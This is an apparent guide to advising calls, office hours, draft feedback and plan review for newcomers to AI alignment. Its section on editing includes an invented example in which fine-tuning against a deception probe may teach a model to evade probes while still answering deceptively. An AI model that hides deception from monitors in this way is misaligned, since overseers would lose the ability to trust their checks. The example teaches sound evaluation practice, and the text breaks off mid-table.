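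Hutchinson was unsure how much the document should help callers plan for themselves and how much it should brief the advisor. Some callers said they would have been happy to prepare more. The team considered asking for a "Plan Z", a fallback in case everything else goes wrong, such as moving back in with one's parents and working in the local library. Hutchinson thought everyone should have one, though an advisor would rarely need to discuss it.

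80,000 Hours could separate the two effects by sending the document to 200 borderline applicants, offering calls to a random half, and comparing the two groups' plans six months later. This would show what the call adds to the document, and would use about a month's worth of calls. Measuring the effect of the document alone would require a third group that received neither.

### The call and what follows it

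In its early years, 80,000 Hours researched each person's situation, talked to them for several hours, did more research and then sent them an answer. It later replaced this with a conversation lasting about an hour that advisors could repeat with many people. For someone early in their career, the conversation usually starts with their present situation and what they would do by default. The advisor then asks them to set their skills aside and consider which problems matter most. Next, they discuss where the person's skills fit, which decisions are coming up, and what to do in the next week, month and year.

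Questions about values can reveal contradictions. Hutchinson gave the example of someone who says they don't care much about people in the distant future but worries a lot about climate change. When she asks why, they may turn out to be thinking of effects well beyond the next 30 years, which means they do care about future people. This could change which career looks best to someone choosing between problems to work on.

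Advisors usually try to add options before removing any, which disappoints some callers who had hoped to leave with fewer. Someone interested in preventing pandemics may know of a few effective altruist organisations because friends work there, but may never have thought of Johns Hopkins University. By the end of a call, Hutchinson aimed for a ranked list with two or three clear favourites and a way to test each. Someone ready to move might test an option by applying for ten jobs. Someone at an earlier stage might read about a field and the jobs in it, then talk to a person who has one, and go on to the next option if the first doesn't appeal.

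She also advised callers to apply for a wide range of jobs, because it is hard to know whether you are overconfident and need some safer options or underconfident and need some more ambitious ones. Applying for the best jobs first helps, since an offer from a second choice makes it harder to keep trying.

The advisors don't usually edit CVs, review cover letters or rehearse interviews. Hutchinson found that calls went less well when people wanted very concrete advice about a specific area, or general advice such as how much money they needed to be happy. So a newcomer to alignment could usefully ask for help choosing between a doctorate and a fellowship, but would do better to discuss a failed experiment with somebody else. The service may be moving towards more specialised advice. In the 2026 advert, 80,000 Hours expects that within a year a new advisor will know two or three subareas well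 enough to challenge senior people who work in them.

Advisors stay in touch with some people after the call. Huon Porteous, now the organisation's director of career services, described an advisor's typical day as about three hours of calls, one hour of preparation and one hour of following up with earlier callers. The organisation can recommend callers for jobs if they agree, and the advising programme has made some small grants to help people change careers. A second call is most likely when something has changed, for example when a person has nearly finished a degree or has explored several options and can't choose between the last two.

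### Calls with volunteers

AI Safety Quest offers 30-minute Navigation Calls with volunteer navigators, who "typically are not experts" in AI safety. The organisation trains its navigators and looks for people who listen well, are willing to learn about the field's organisations and resources, and ideally have been through a difficult career change. On a call, the navigator helps the person map out areas to focus on, choose concrete next steps and find others with similar interests or complementary skills.

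Each navigator takes one to four calls a week. Matching the number of calls 80,000 Hours held in 2024 would take 6 to 25 navigators working all year. This is feasible for a volunteer group, though in autumn 2025 AI Safety Quest was hoping to recruit only two more navigators.

Calls with volunteers mainly suit beginners. A volunteer who has spent some months learning which courses, groups and programmes exist can tell a beginner most of what they need for a first step, and may remember better than an expert what was confusing. These calls also suit people whom a selective service would turn down. The AISafety.com list *Advisors* notes that 80,000 Hours does not accept all applications, but has no such note for AI Safety Quest. A volunteer is unlikely to spot a flaw in a research plan, or to know a hiring manager who will trust their recommendation. Someone who has already taken the introductory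 courses and applied for several fellowships may learn little from the call.

### Calls by invitation

Arkose, which has since closed, invited 200 to 500 machine-learning professionals from its database each week to book a call, and 2.3% responded, or about 5 to 12 people a week. Between December 2023 and June 2025 it held calls with 311 professionals. More than half of its calls came from emails to researchers whose work had been accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). Arkose first filtered the list for those most likely to benefit.

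If Arkose had kept up this pace for the whole period, it would have received between 350 and 900 responses, more than the number of people it spoke to. Either it sent fewer emails at some times, or many responses did not lead to a call.

Arkose's calls averaged 37 minutes and ranged from 10 to 79, and 96% of participants had only one. Many participants knew a great deal about machine learning and little about AI safety, so the advisor would introduce the catastrophic risks from AI and then relate current research directions to the person's expertise. They also discussed specific jobs, funding and training, and any plans the person already had. Advisors at 80,000 Hours can usually assume that a caller has done some reading about the problem and wants to help, whereas Arkose's advisors had to spend part of the call making the case for working on it.

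Arkose added two inexpensive kinds of follow-up. More than a third of the people it spoke to (114) chose to set goals and have Arkose check on their progress. Arkose also kept a list of 41 AI safety experts and introduced participants to one when their research interests clearly matched. Experts therefore gave their time only after Arkose had found a promising person and explained the basics.

An invitation removes some of the reasons suitable people don't apply. Someone who gets an email about their own published work has less reason to think that advice is meant for more impressive people. They also don't have to know already that the service exists or write an application. The outreach that 80,000 Hours began in 2025 has the same advantage.

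The disadvantage is that the service has to find people first, and conference papers and professional profiles mostly identify people who are already established. Arkose could not easily have found a self-taught programmer or a physics student with one unpublished project. If that student is also underconfident, they may never apply to 80,000 Hours. AI Safety Quest might seem less intimidating because the call is with a peer, but the student would still have to hear about it and book the call.

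## Researchers' office hours and one-person offers

Newcomers can also go directly to a researcher. Several people in or near alignment have independently offered free calls, usually by posting a booking link on LessWrong. They have no staff to read applications, so most take whoever books. Few have published how many people they spoke to.

### Six offers

In *Book a Time to Chat about Interp Research*, Logan Riggs offered at least 20 hours of calls in December 2024 to people working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He would review a paper or some code, suggest next steps or help present results, but he ruled out large coding jobs. He was burnt out on coding for his own project but found he could talk about research all day without tiring. He asked callers to send a short note or a link to their paper beforehand, and told them to have "a low bar" for booking.

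Gurkenglas, the only person on AISafety.com's list who gives technical research advice to anyone, has posted such an offer twice, in June 2021 and January 2025. In the first post, *Would you like me to debug your math?*, Gurkenglas offered to watch people work over a shared screen and point out mistakes that wasted computing time or reduced accuracy. In the second, *I'm offering free math consultations!*, Gurkenglas recalled that four people, almost everyone who had used the earlier offer, had written praise. Most of them had gained most from advice on using a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and displays the values inside it. Gurkenglas thinks that programmers usually get stuck because they are wrong about what their program is doing, and that people who print out only a few values tend to miss the anomaly.

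Carson Jones offered conversations about research habits. Jones had spent four years in operations at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment organisation, and was not a researcher. Jones mainly asked questions that drew out people's own ideas for improving. Researchers at several organisations had told Jones that they worked on their skills less than they thought they should, and found it difficult or unpleasant when they tried.

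Other hosts have preferred group calls. The organiser of *Alignment Researcher Coffee Time (in Walled Garden)* set up a weekly online hour for researchers who wanted to talk to a range of people without arranging separate calls. By default, it was open only to members of the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, and people they invited, mostly so that nobody had to explain the basics of AI risk every week. The organiser still welcomed anyone who had read some of the forum's posts and was starting to understand the field. The time suited people from California to Israel, but not those elsewhere in Asia or in Australia.

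For comparison, two people have offered office hours in general machine learning. Shagun began with four 15-minute slots a month in August 2025 and had raised this to six by January 2026 (*AI Office Hours*, 2025). Shagun wants each caller to leave with a clear next step and a new resource or perspective, and does not debug code, review full papers, refer people for jobs or supervise projects. Eric Jang started weekly sessions in 2020 for researchers from non-traditional backgrounds and has mentored about 100 people, helping some of them get a first job in machine learning (*ML Office Hours, v.2.0*).

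| Host | Who could come | Time offered | Known uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riggs | Junior and senior interpretability researchers | At least 20 hours in a month | Not published |
| Gurkenglas | Anyone who found the post | No stated limit | 5 meetings from about 280 views (first post) |
| Jones | Any alignment researcher | 60-minute calls, once or repeatedly | A "few" when the offer went up |
| Coffee Time | Alignment Forum members and their guests | One hour a week | Not published |
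| Shagun | First come, first served, by form | Six 15-minute slots a month | Enough demand to add two slots |
| Jang | Researchers from non-traditional backgrounds | Weekly at first, now on request by form | About 100 people |

### Senior researchers and funders

Few senior alignment researchers seem to have held public office hours in 2025 or 2026. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that he gets more emails than he has time to answer. He often replies if it takes less than a minute, but he has a high bar for anything longer. He sends people who ask for mentorship to MATS, the main way he takes on mentees. He has held office hours for the audience of a talk, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, which is easier to limit than an open invitation.

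Nanda also thinks newcomers write to the wrong people. They pick the most prominent person in a field, who is also the busiest, when someone who joined the team six months ago could answer a technical question and is more likely to have time. He suggests writing to a paper's first author rather than the senior academic listed last. A newcomer without credentials can show competence by asking a good question, such as whether a particular extension of the paper makes sense.

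Most of the other recent sessions took place in San Francisco. Softmax holds *Alignment Hours*, an informal monthly gathering for researchers and engineers, at its office. Mox, a coworking space, advertised a drop-in day with three sets of office hours in a listing that was online in May 2026. The hosts were Austin Chen of the funder Manifund, Karl Koch of the AI Whistleblower Initiative and Chana Messinger of 80,000 Hours, and 35 people had signed up. Mox has also hosted *AI Safety & Biosecurity Career Pivot Office Hours*, where visitors might get relevant resources, next steps or an introduction.

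Chen's session is the only recent example found of a funder taking drop-in questions from potential applicants. Other funders limit contact in different ways. UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute) held a webinar for its Alignment Project and put its answers to questions in a shared document, but declined to answer individual emails, citing fairness. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* mentions a possible short call, but only for proposals that pass an initial review. In *Accelerating Safely*, Geoff Ralston promised weekly office hours to start-ups his fund had already backed. Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy took questions at Mox's *Technical AI Safety Grantmaking Q+A* in November 2025, but the purpose was to recruit grantmakers.

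Grantmakers' time is scarce. According to *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a job advert for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, or more than $15,000 per hour over about 2,000 working hours. At that rate, an hour of open questions is hard to justify unless it leads to a good grant that nobody would otherwise have proposed.

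The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, then a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote in *You can talk to EA Funds before applying* (evhub, 2021) that he never received applications for many grants he wanted to make, because people were "too intimidated" or did not realise that their idea could get money. He invited private messages from anyone with an idea who was not planning to apply anywhere. Managers of two sister funds, including Michelle Hutchinson, joined the offer. None of them seems to have published how many people wrote.

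### Why some offers go unused

In January 2025, Gurkenglas was wishing for a full schedule, while 80,000 Hours had received about 8,000 more applications than it held calls in the year just ended. Audience size probably explains much of this difference. Gurkenglas's post led to five meetings from about 280 views, or 1.8%, not far below the 2.3% response rate to Arkose's emails. But Arkose emailed hundreds of people every week, while a forum post gets most of its readers in its first few days. At 1.8%, a host who wanted ten meetings a week would need about 560 new readers a week. The comparison is rough, because Arkose chose whom to email and not every response became a call. Still, it gives little reason to think Gurkenglas's readers were unusually reluctant to meet.

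A clearer description might have raised the percentage. One commenter on the 2025 post was confused that an offer of "math consultations" led into advice about programming, and could not tell whether it was for mathematicians, programmers or AI safety researchers. The wording around the booking link could also suggest that the link was free but the consultation was not. The commenter added that most LessWrong readers would not recognise the author's name. Gurkenglas edited the post. On the 2021 offer, a reader asked in the comments whether it was still open. It was, but Gurkenglas noticed about a year later that nobody had answered in public.

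People also hesitate to impose. A user who had already worked with Gurkenglas wrote under the 2021 post that, as a stranger, they would probably not have responded to it. They found it hard to approach someone they did not know, and might have felt that their work did not justify taking up that person's time. Their way of working also seemed fine to them, so they would not have known what they were missing. Reassurance can help with the first two obstacles, but to overcome the third, a host has to show what changed for earlier users. One earlier user did this by listing the debugging methods, shortcuts and tests he had picked up in a single session.

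An application process may make it easier to accept help. Applicants approved by 80,000 Hours know that an advisor thinks the call is worth having. Gurkenglas accepts everyone who finds the post, so readers have to decide for themselves whether they deserve the time, and modest readers may decide they don't.

### What university office hours suggest

University teachers also struggle to fill their office hours, even though their students know who they are. The Teaching Professor's *Why Students Don't Attend Office Hours* describes a survey of more than 600 students, 66% of whom had never gone to office hours for the course in question. Not knowing the host therefore cannot fully explain why people don't come.

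Students often skip office hours for mundane reasons. Hsu, Rowland-Goldsmith and Schwartz (2022), in *Student motivations and barriers toward online and in-person office hours*, surveyed science students and instructors at Chapman University in California. More than 500 students replied, as Supiano (2022) reported in *Crossed Wires*, and 40% cited schedule conflicts as a reason for not attending. Only 16% of instructors mentioned this. More than a quarter of instructors blamed a lack of effort, which 6% of students mentioned. Many students said they had no questions. About 11% of instructors saw office hours as a chance to discuss careers and research opportunities, but no students did.

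Embarrassment also discourages people from asking for help, and helpers tend to underestimate it. Bohns and Flynn (2010), in *Why Didn't You Just Ask?*, asked 35 student advisors on a business course and 91 teaching assistants to predict how many students would approach them during a term. The advisors expected 12.6 on average and got 7.6, and the assistants expected 17.8 and got 14.7. In a separate experiment, people who imagined needing help rated a request as less likely than people who imagined giving it, partly because they expected asking to be more uncomfortable. Bohns and Flynn warn that helpers may take low attendance as a sign that nobody needs them, and cut back their hours.

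They also tested two versions of a memo inviting new employees to use a mentoring scheme. One stressed how useful mentors were, and the other said that asking could feel awkward and that nobody should worry about looking foolish. Students playing the new employee thought the reassuring memo would work better, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the other. Those playing the mentor saw no clear difference. The students were guessing about an imaginary workplace, so the result is only modest support for reassuring people. Gurkenglas had reassured readers in 2021 that an embarrassing way of working was fine and made them more likely to benefit.

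People who need more help can also be more reluctant to ask for it. Dauber and Hsu (2025), in *Factors Influencing Student Motivations and Experiences in STEM Course Office Hours*, found that some students saw more drawbacks to attending when they had less confidence in their ability in the course. But Gao, Heckman and Lynch (2022), in *Who Uses Office Hours?*, found that computing students with low confidence were more active in online office hours. Less confident students have more questions, and may ask them when the setting is comfortable enough. Demand can also be very uneven, so office hours can be busy even if most people never come. *A Berkeley View of Teaching CS at Scale* records that 50 students in a class of over 1,400 asked half of all the questions in office hours.

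Teachers have tried several ways to bring in the rest. Vanessa Bohns writes in *Fear factor* (2021) that she requires all her students to visit once, so that nobody feels singled out. One of the 18 instructors interviewed for *Exploring Variations in STEM Instructors' Approaches to Office Hours* wrote to students a week or two before a group project was due and offered to meet them. Other instructors in the study kept quiet about their hours because they wanted fewer visitors. Wichita State University recommends the name "student hours" because some students think "office hours" are when a teacher is working and does not want to be disturbed.

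The format of these offers may matter more than what they are called. Most of the students in *Everyone is new to this* (2021), a study of online learning, found online office hours easier to attend, and several liked listening to other people's questions with their cameras off. Having to book an appointment seemed to put students off, because the visit felt more formal and they could no longer listen in. Almost all the one-person offers in alignment require a booking. A host whose slots go unbooked could instead keep a video room open at a fixed hour each week and let people come without a question. This would take little effort to try, but the case for it rests on what students say they like. *Frequency, topic, and preferences* also notes, in its review of earlier research, that few students use online office hours either.

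A researcher who holds office hours can't require newcomers to alignment to visit, as a teacher can with students. However, a course or fellowship could require one short visit to a researcher as part of its programme.

### Twenty minutes on a stalled experiment

Suppose a student is trying to repeat a published result. In the original experiment, a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could tell whether the statement the model was processing was true or false 95% of the time. The student uses a much smaller model and tests the probe on 200 new statements, half of them true. It gets 54% right, and after two weeks the student doesn't know whether the problem is the smaller model or the code.

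The researcher spends the first four minutes finding out what the student ran and what they have already checked. With 200 statements, guessing would score between about 43% and 57% nineteen times out of twenty, so 54% is no evidence that the probe has learned anything. The researcher then suggests using the same code to train a control probe on something the model must represent, such as whether the statement is about a city or an animal. On a small model this takes a minute or two. The control probe gets 49%, which suggests the problem is in the code.

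By the tenth minute they are looking at individual examples in a debugger, where "Paris is in France" has the label "false". The program shuffles the statements before feeding them to the model but leaves the labels in their original order, so the probe has been learning from random answers. The student fixes one line and runs both tests again. The control rises to 97% and the original test to 71%.

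The researcher and the student now know that there was a bug and that the small model carries some information about truth. They can't find out during the session why the result is still so far below 95%. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, since the margin of error on 71% is about 6 points either way. The cause could be the smaller model, the difference between the student's statements and the paper's, or probing the wrong layer of the network. In the last five minutes, the researcher can put the next tests in order of effort, starting with every layer of the same model, then the paper's own statements, and then a larger model. The student will need days to run them.

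The probe might be detecting how familiar a statement sounds rather than whether it is true, and the researcher can't rule this out without a new set of statements designed for the purpose. The researcher also can't tell from one bug whether the student would make a good researcher.

The student also has to pick the right host. Gurkenglas would gladly take this session, but Shagun does not debug code. An AI coding agent could probably find the shuffled labels without either of them. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that newcomers who don't use language models are making a mistake, and suggested asking one what is missing from a research plan. A student who used a language model first could arrive with the 71% result and spend all twenty minutes on what to test next.

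## Feedback on forum drafts and research proposals

A student who has explained the 71% result will probably want to publish it, and newcomers to alignment often publish on LessWrong or the EA Forum. Both sites have offered free feedback on drafts about any subject that suits the forum, so most of what users and editors have written about these offers covers alignment posts together with posts on charity, reasoning and many other subjects.

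### From one moderator to a contract editor

In *Feedback available for EA Forum drafts (suspended)*, Aaron Gertler (2019) offered to read drafts of any EA Forum post. Gertler moderated the forum and worked as a writer and editor at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs it. Authors emailed him a Google Doc, a deadline and a note on the kind of comments they wanted. He suggested major changes and pointed out unclear sentences, but rarely had time for a full copyedit. If someone else knew the subject better, he would ask the author's permission to send them the draft. He also commented on ideas not yet written up, which comes close to proposal review.

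By November 2020 Gertler had worked with 70 people, about four new people a month. He asked them all how satisfied they were, and the 39 who replied gave an average rating of 8.3 out of 10. When one reader of the offer was hesitant to use much of his time, Gertler replied that giving feedback drained him much less than other parts of his job. He stopped in December 2021, when he left CEA, and invited anyone who wanted to take over to get in touch.

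Three months earlier, LessWrong had started a more ambitious service, which Ruby (2021) announced in *LessWrong is providing feedback and proofreading on drafts as a service*. The team thought that many good posts never appeared because their authors were afraid of making an obvious mistake in public or getting no response. Asking a friend to check a draft helps, but people can only ask for so many favours. Under the new service, staff or volunteers would do quick checks and a professional copy editor would do the longer edits. The team would also try to find experts for authors who wanted an opinion on a point about biology or AI.

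By April 2022 one contract editor, Justis, was handling nearly all the requests. He still ran the service in 2025, when he wrote that he had been editing in this community for about a decade and could follow most technical drafts. The 2021 plan also included finding outside experts, but his description of the service does not, so an author with a difficult technical argument may not get one.

### Making a request

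In May 2025, Justis explained in *PSA* how the feedback service works, partly because its button was confusing people. The button is at the bottom of LessWrong's post editor and opens a chat with Justis, which startles many users. He asks what sort of feedback they would like. People often click the button by mistake, and if they tell him so, he won't read the draft.

The author might ask for a check of spelling, clarity or argument, or ask whether the post suits LessWrong. Justis reads the draft and, if the author wrote it in the site's standard editor, can put comments and suggested changes directly in the text. He also sends more general comments through the chat, unless the author doesn't want them. He aims to do this within about a day. When a user asked about the best time for a quick reply, the answer was evening on the US East Coast. Authors can ignore any of the comments, and most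 don't credit him when they publish.

He will read a whole series of posts, one at a time or together. He will also read something written for another site if the author plans to post it on LessWrong too. If the author has a reason not to post it there, as might happen with an academic paper, LessWrong decides case by case.

A specific request helps the editor decide where to spend time. In one of Gertler's sample requests, an imaginary newcomer worries about boring experienced readers with something obvious and asks whether earlier posts covered the same points. Someone writing about alignment could say that they trust the experiment in the second section but are unsure whether the third section follows from it.

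In 2021, the feedback request button didn't work for LessWrong users who had hidden the chat tool in their settings. One waited several days for comments before concluding that the request had probably failed. An author who clicks the button and sees no chat window can check that setting or email the team.

The EA Forum had the same editor and a similar button in May 2025. There, Justis asked authors to share the draft with him in the forum's editor or send him a Google Doc link.

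### Getting help without karma

Users need 100 karma to use the LessWrong button and 200 to use the EA Forum one. They earn karma when other people vote for their posts and comments, so someone about to publish for the first time usually has very little.

Several people objected to the LessWrong threshold when the service began. One thought that anyone with 100 karma had probably already learned to write for the site, and that the help should go to readers who had not yet dared to post. Another had tried to write feedback to everyone who entered the AI Alignment Prize, and had found this valuable for both the entrants and himself. A third suggested reviewing one draft from each newcomer before applying the threshold.

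The team answered that newcomers are the largest group and that many of them would send in drafts they had put little work into. It also thought 100 karma was easy to earn by commenting. If a typical comment gains 4 karma, that takes 25 comments, or a few weeks of regular participation. This is reasonable to ask of someone who wants to join the forum, but a nuisance for a doctoral student who has one good result and doesn't want to spend a month commenting.

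In 2021 LessWrong invited people below the 100-karma threshold to ask for feedback through the site chat or by email, and said it might make an exception for them. It was especially open to researchers who had written a lot elsewhere and were new to the site. A team member said in the comments that they expected to give at least some feedback on any draft anyone sent. These statements are five years old, but a newcomer can check whether they still hold by sending the team one message.

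In May 2025, anyone could ask the EA Forum team for feedback on drafts, whatever their karma, though the team warned that its replies might be slower and less detailed than Justis's. The team now has less time for this. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, Sarah (2026) estimated that CEA had just over 1.5 full-time equivalent staff working on the forum in 2026, down from about five before the 2025 cuts. Toby Tremlett, the contact named in the 2025 notice, now runs the whole forum.

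An author can also publish a rough draft and let readers comment. The EA Forum holds a Draft Amnesty Week for this, and its *Draft Amnesty (2026)* supplies a label warning readers not to expect a polished post. The author can ask for help developing the idea, for the usual constructive comments, or for unrestrained criticism. No editor has to read the draft first, but the author's early mistakes are public.

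### Why one editor can keep up

In almost four years, LessWrong asked only one user to slow down, and by May 2025 the EA Forum had never had to ask anyone. In a comment on Julia Wise's *It could be useful if someone ran a copyediting service* (2022), Justis reported that he had edited 32 posts that April, slightly more than usual, and still had time for more. If each draft took one to two hours, 32 of them would have filled one or two working weeks.

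By comparison, 80,000 Hours received an average of 787 applications a month in 2024, about 25 times as many. Its application form takes ten minutes, while a forum post takes hours or days to write, and most people who are vaguely curious about a subject never finish one. Requiring a draft therefore does much of the screening before anyone asks for help, and the karma threshold screens out some more people.

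But some of the people who don't use the service would have benefited from it. Two readers of the 2025 announcement said they had not known about it, though it was then more than three and a half years old. Justis also thought that users worried too much about whether they were using it properly. The service may have spare capacity partly because of the same reluctance to impose that left Gurkenglas with free slots.

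With a language model, someone can now generate 3,000 words on alignment in a minute, and LessWrong's moderators report that large numbers of new users submit such text every day. A feedback button open to everyone would probably attract a lot of it, so the case for a threshold is stronger than it was in 2021, although honest beginners still need comments as much as they did then.

A 2021 suggestion was that authors review two or three drafts by other people in return for reviews of their own drafts. This would have made room for beginners without adding to the editor's work. Beginners can tell each other where they got lost, and two of them may notice different things, but they are much less likely to know that a popular experimental method has a flaw.

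### What an editor can fix

In *Editing Advice for LessWrong Users* (April 2022), Justis described the most common problems. He was most confident in his advice about the word "this", which writers often use to refer to something in the previous sentence when that sentence contains two or three things it could mean. He suggested searching the draft for the word and replacing it with the thing it refers to wherever the meaning is unclear.

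He next complained that authors hedge too much. LessWrong's readers value careful claims, so authors pile up words such as "might", "possibly" and "I suspect", hedging claims they have already hedged. He recommended hedging only as much as the evidence calls for, and doing it once. He also advised authors to split long sentences and to explain specialist terms with links and examples. An author who tries to replace a borrowed term with plain words may discover that they weren't clear about what they meant by it.

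Here is an invented paragraph from a newcomer's draft, with all of these faults:

> Since probes can catch deception, we fine-tuned against one. Deception measured by a second probe fell from 40% to 3%, which suggests that this training might make models somewhat more honest.

The editor would first have to ask what fell to 3%. It could be the share of answers that were deceptive, the share flagged by the first probe or the share flagged by the second. Once the author had answered, the paragraph might become:

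> We trained two probes to recognise deceptive answers from a model's internal activity. We then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to lower the first probe's score. The second probe, which we didn't use in the fine-tuning, flagged 40% of the model's answers before it and 3% after. The drop suggests that fine-tuning made the model more honest.

The second version is longer and much easier to check. The reader knows what the authors measured, and a single "suggests" replaces a string of qualifications. A good editor with no background in alignment could make these changes.

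That editor might also find the argument convincing. The authors seem to have taken a sensible precaution by testing the model with a probe they had not trained it against. An interpretability researcher would want to know how the second probe was made. Suppose both probes were trained on the same example answers and the same layer of the original model. They would then probably detect nearly the same pattern of activity, and fine-tuning that hid the pattern from the first would also hide it from the second. The model could be giving just as many deceptive answers as before, with neither probe detecting them.

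The researcher might suggest asking the fine-tuned model 200 questions it used to answer deceptively and checking its new answers against the facts. If 78 answers are still deceptive, the true rate is 39% and the fine-tuning has taught the model to evade probes. The last sentence of the edited paragraph would then be wrong, even though the paragraph is clear.

The LessWrong service suits an author who has a sound argument and wants others to follow it. An author who doubts the argument itself can still start there, because a specialist will find any mistake faster in the edited draft. They should then send that draft to someone who has done similar experiments, such as the first author of a paper they cite.

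### Language models as editors

In May 2025 Justis said that he ran posts for his own blog through several language models. He found them poor at catching subtle inconsistencies. When they reworded a sentence for clarity, they often changed its meaning, and they nearly always made the writing more like their own. He thought good human editors were still better, though he acknowledged that he was likely to think so, and he suggested that authors try both.

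The models he was describing are now well out of date. He returned to the subject in March 2026 in *Don't Let LLMs Write For You*, with an example from his own work. He had to revise an academic paper's abstract to satisfy its reviewers, so he gave Claude the paper and their comments. The result looked good. He then wrote his own version from scratch and noticed that Claude had included unnecessary details and stressed points that mattered little. When he asked Claude to check his version, it raised two small objections, and he agreed with one.

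He advises writers to use models to find sources and check facts, to expect mistakes in both, and to write the text themselves. He is particularly wary of asking a model to find holes in a muddled argument. In his experience, the model invents some objections, the author adds a qualification for each, and the post ends up with many caveats and no clear idea. A human editor would be more likely to ask what the author meant.

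One commenter objected that Justis notices only bad AI writing because he mistakes good AI writing for human work. The commenter had asked two models to review recent blind tests, and by their account most readers did no better than chance at telling AI text from human text. Most of those tests used models from 2023 and 2024. The objection weakens Justis's claim that readers who pay attention will recognise AI writing, although expert users of the models tended to do better in the tests. The dispute matters less to someone who wants comments on a draft, who needs to know whether the model finds real mistakes. One abstract can't settle that, but an author can find out with little effort by asking a model first and checking how many of its criticisms still seem right on a second reading.

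Both forums changed their rules on AI writing in 2026. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* requires authors to put text that a model wrote or substantially revised into a labelled block. Text that a model only lightly edited is exempt, as is text that the author wrote after using a model for research. Software scans posts by both new and established users and automatically rejects those that seem to contain too much unlabelled AI text. A new user's post probably won't be approved either if it consists mostly of labelled blocks.

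A newcomer who pastes a draft into a chatbot and asks for a better version could therefore be unable to publish it. Asking the chatbot for criticism and then making the changes by hand is safe. One moderator said that people who don't seek such criticism for serious writing are arguably making a mistake. The new text editor lets an AI agent leave comments in the margin of a draft, much as Justis does.

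The line between light and heavy editing is still unclear. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, dictates rough drafts, has a model tidy them up in his own style and then edits the result. He worried that he would have to label several widely read posts under the rules, including a guide to becoming an interpretability researcher. The moderators replied that all of them were fine and had scored zero on the detector. They added that authors could ask about a particular draft before publishing.

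The EA Forum first asked authors to disclose their use of AI. Some disclosed help that didn't matter, while others posted text that was largely a model's work and claimed to have edited it heavily. Since July 2026, under the *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (2026), software has scanned every post and labelled those that are partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Authors can see the label before publishing by saving the post as a draft, and can dispute it with the moderators. The policy recommends asking a model for feedback and then revising the post in response.

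Neither set of rules replaces the human editor. Justis mentioned in March 2026 that he made his edits for LessWrong without language models, so that service was still running then. It is less clear whether the EA Forum still offers editing. The forum has moved to new software since he described its button in 2025, and nobody seems to have said whether the service survived the move. Authors with 200 karma can look for the button, and others can write to the moderators.

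### Reviewing the plan before the work starts

The probe experiment was flawed before the authors trained anything. A specialist could have objected after reading just "we will check the result with a second probe" in a plan. The authors could then have added the 200 marked questions to their first small trial. They would have learned within days that the model was still deceptive, and could have spent the following weeks finding out why.

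As a rough calculation, suppose 100 newcomers each plan a three-month project, and 30 of the plans have a flaw that will waste eight weeks of work. A reviewer who spends an hour on each plan and spots half of these flaws saves 15 × 8 = 120 weeks, or 1.2 weeks of a newcomer's time for every hour of review. A reviewer who waits for the finished drafts has more information and might spot 20 of the 30 flaws, but by then all 30 newcomers have lost the eight weeks. The later review would still stop 20 of them from publishing a false conclusion, which matters to their readers and their reputations.

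This estimate overstates the benefit of early review, since people abandon many of their plans. If only half of the newcomers start, the saving falls to 60 weeks, or three working days for each hour of review, which is still worthwhile even with such rough numbers. Some flaws are also easy to fix later. If the fine-tuned model from the probe paper still exists, marking 200 answers takes an afternoon, although the paper may then have to drop its main claim.

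Early review of a plan works best for mistakes of design, such as a missing comparison, a measurement that can't answer the question, or a project that somebody has already done. It can't catch mistakes in the code, such as the shuffled labels that spoiled the student's experiment in the office-hours example. People also find it easier to change their minds at this stage, before they have spent three months on an experiment and have a strong reason to defend it.

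Some scientific journals apply the same idea through registered reports, in which reviewers assess the question and methods before researchers collect data. Newcomers to alignment have no single equivalent, but several kinds of organisation comment on plans for their own purposes.

AI Safety Camp is a part-time online programme in which project leads recruit small teams. Prospective leads submit written plans, and the organisers comment on promising ones before anyone applies to join. They want to know how the project could reduce risks from AI, what the team will do first, what it will fall back on if the main idea fails, and whether the work could do harm. These questions are useful for someone who has a method in mind but has not thought much about what would happen if it worked. The camp has usually begun in January, so a lead needs a plan by the previous autumn.

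Effective Thesis helps at an even earlier stage, when a student is choosing a topic or explaining why it matters. AISafety.com still listed it as active in March 2026. A student could use it to choose between two possible dissertations, but would then need a supervisor or another specialist to check the experiments.

Funders read many research plans, but most applicants learn little from them beyond the decision. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical AI safety research proposals, which closed in April, asked applicants to start with an expression of interest of at most 300 words. This spared people with unsuitable ideas from writing a full proposal. But 300 words leave little room for methods, so an encouraging reply indicated that the topic and applicant looked promising, but little about whether the experiment would work. Foresight Institute and UK AISI also limit their contact with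 applicants. Evan Hubinger's 2021 offer to discuss ideas with people who had no plans to apply was unusual.

Applicants for a grant or a place on a programme have a reason to play down the weakest part of their plan, which is the part that most needs attention. A reader who has no money or places to give out can ask about that part without putting the applicant at risk, so it makes sense to show the plan to such a reader before sending it to a funder.

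A newcomer who knows nobody suitable can use the forums for this too. When LessWrong started its editing service, it invited authors to discuss ideas for posts before writing them. A one-page research plan makes a good short post. The plan should state the question, the experiment, the result the author expects and the result that would prove them wrong. The author can then ask readers for the simplest other explanation of the expected result. For the probe experiment, somebody might have commented that the model could learn to fool both probes.

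## What users say afterwards

Aaron Gertler's draft feedback got high ratings, but almost half of the authors he had helped did not reply. Users who answer also rate advising calls highly. The table gives results from 80,000 Hours, from Arkose and from a set of research interviews described in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*. In early 2022 Vael Gates, who later founded Arkose, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, presenting arguments for worrying about advanced AI and asking what they thought. Gates was studying their opinions, but the conversations were much like Arkose's later calls.

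| Survey | Subject of the question | Timing | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, 2020–2024 | Usefulness, from 1 to 7 | Probably soon after the call | Not published | Yearly averages of 5.88 to 6.03 |
| 80,000 Hours, undated | Recommending advising to a friend | Not published | Not published | 95% would |
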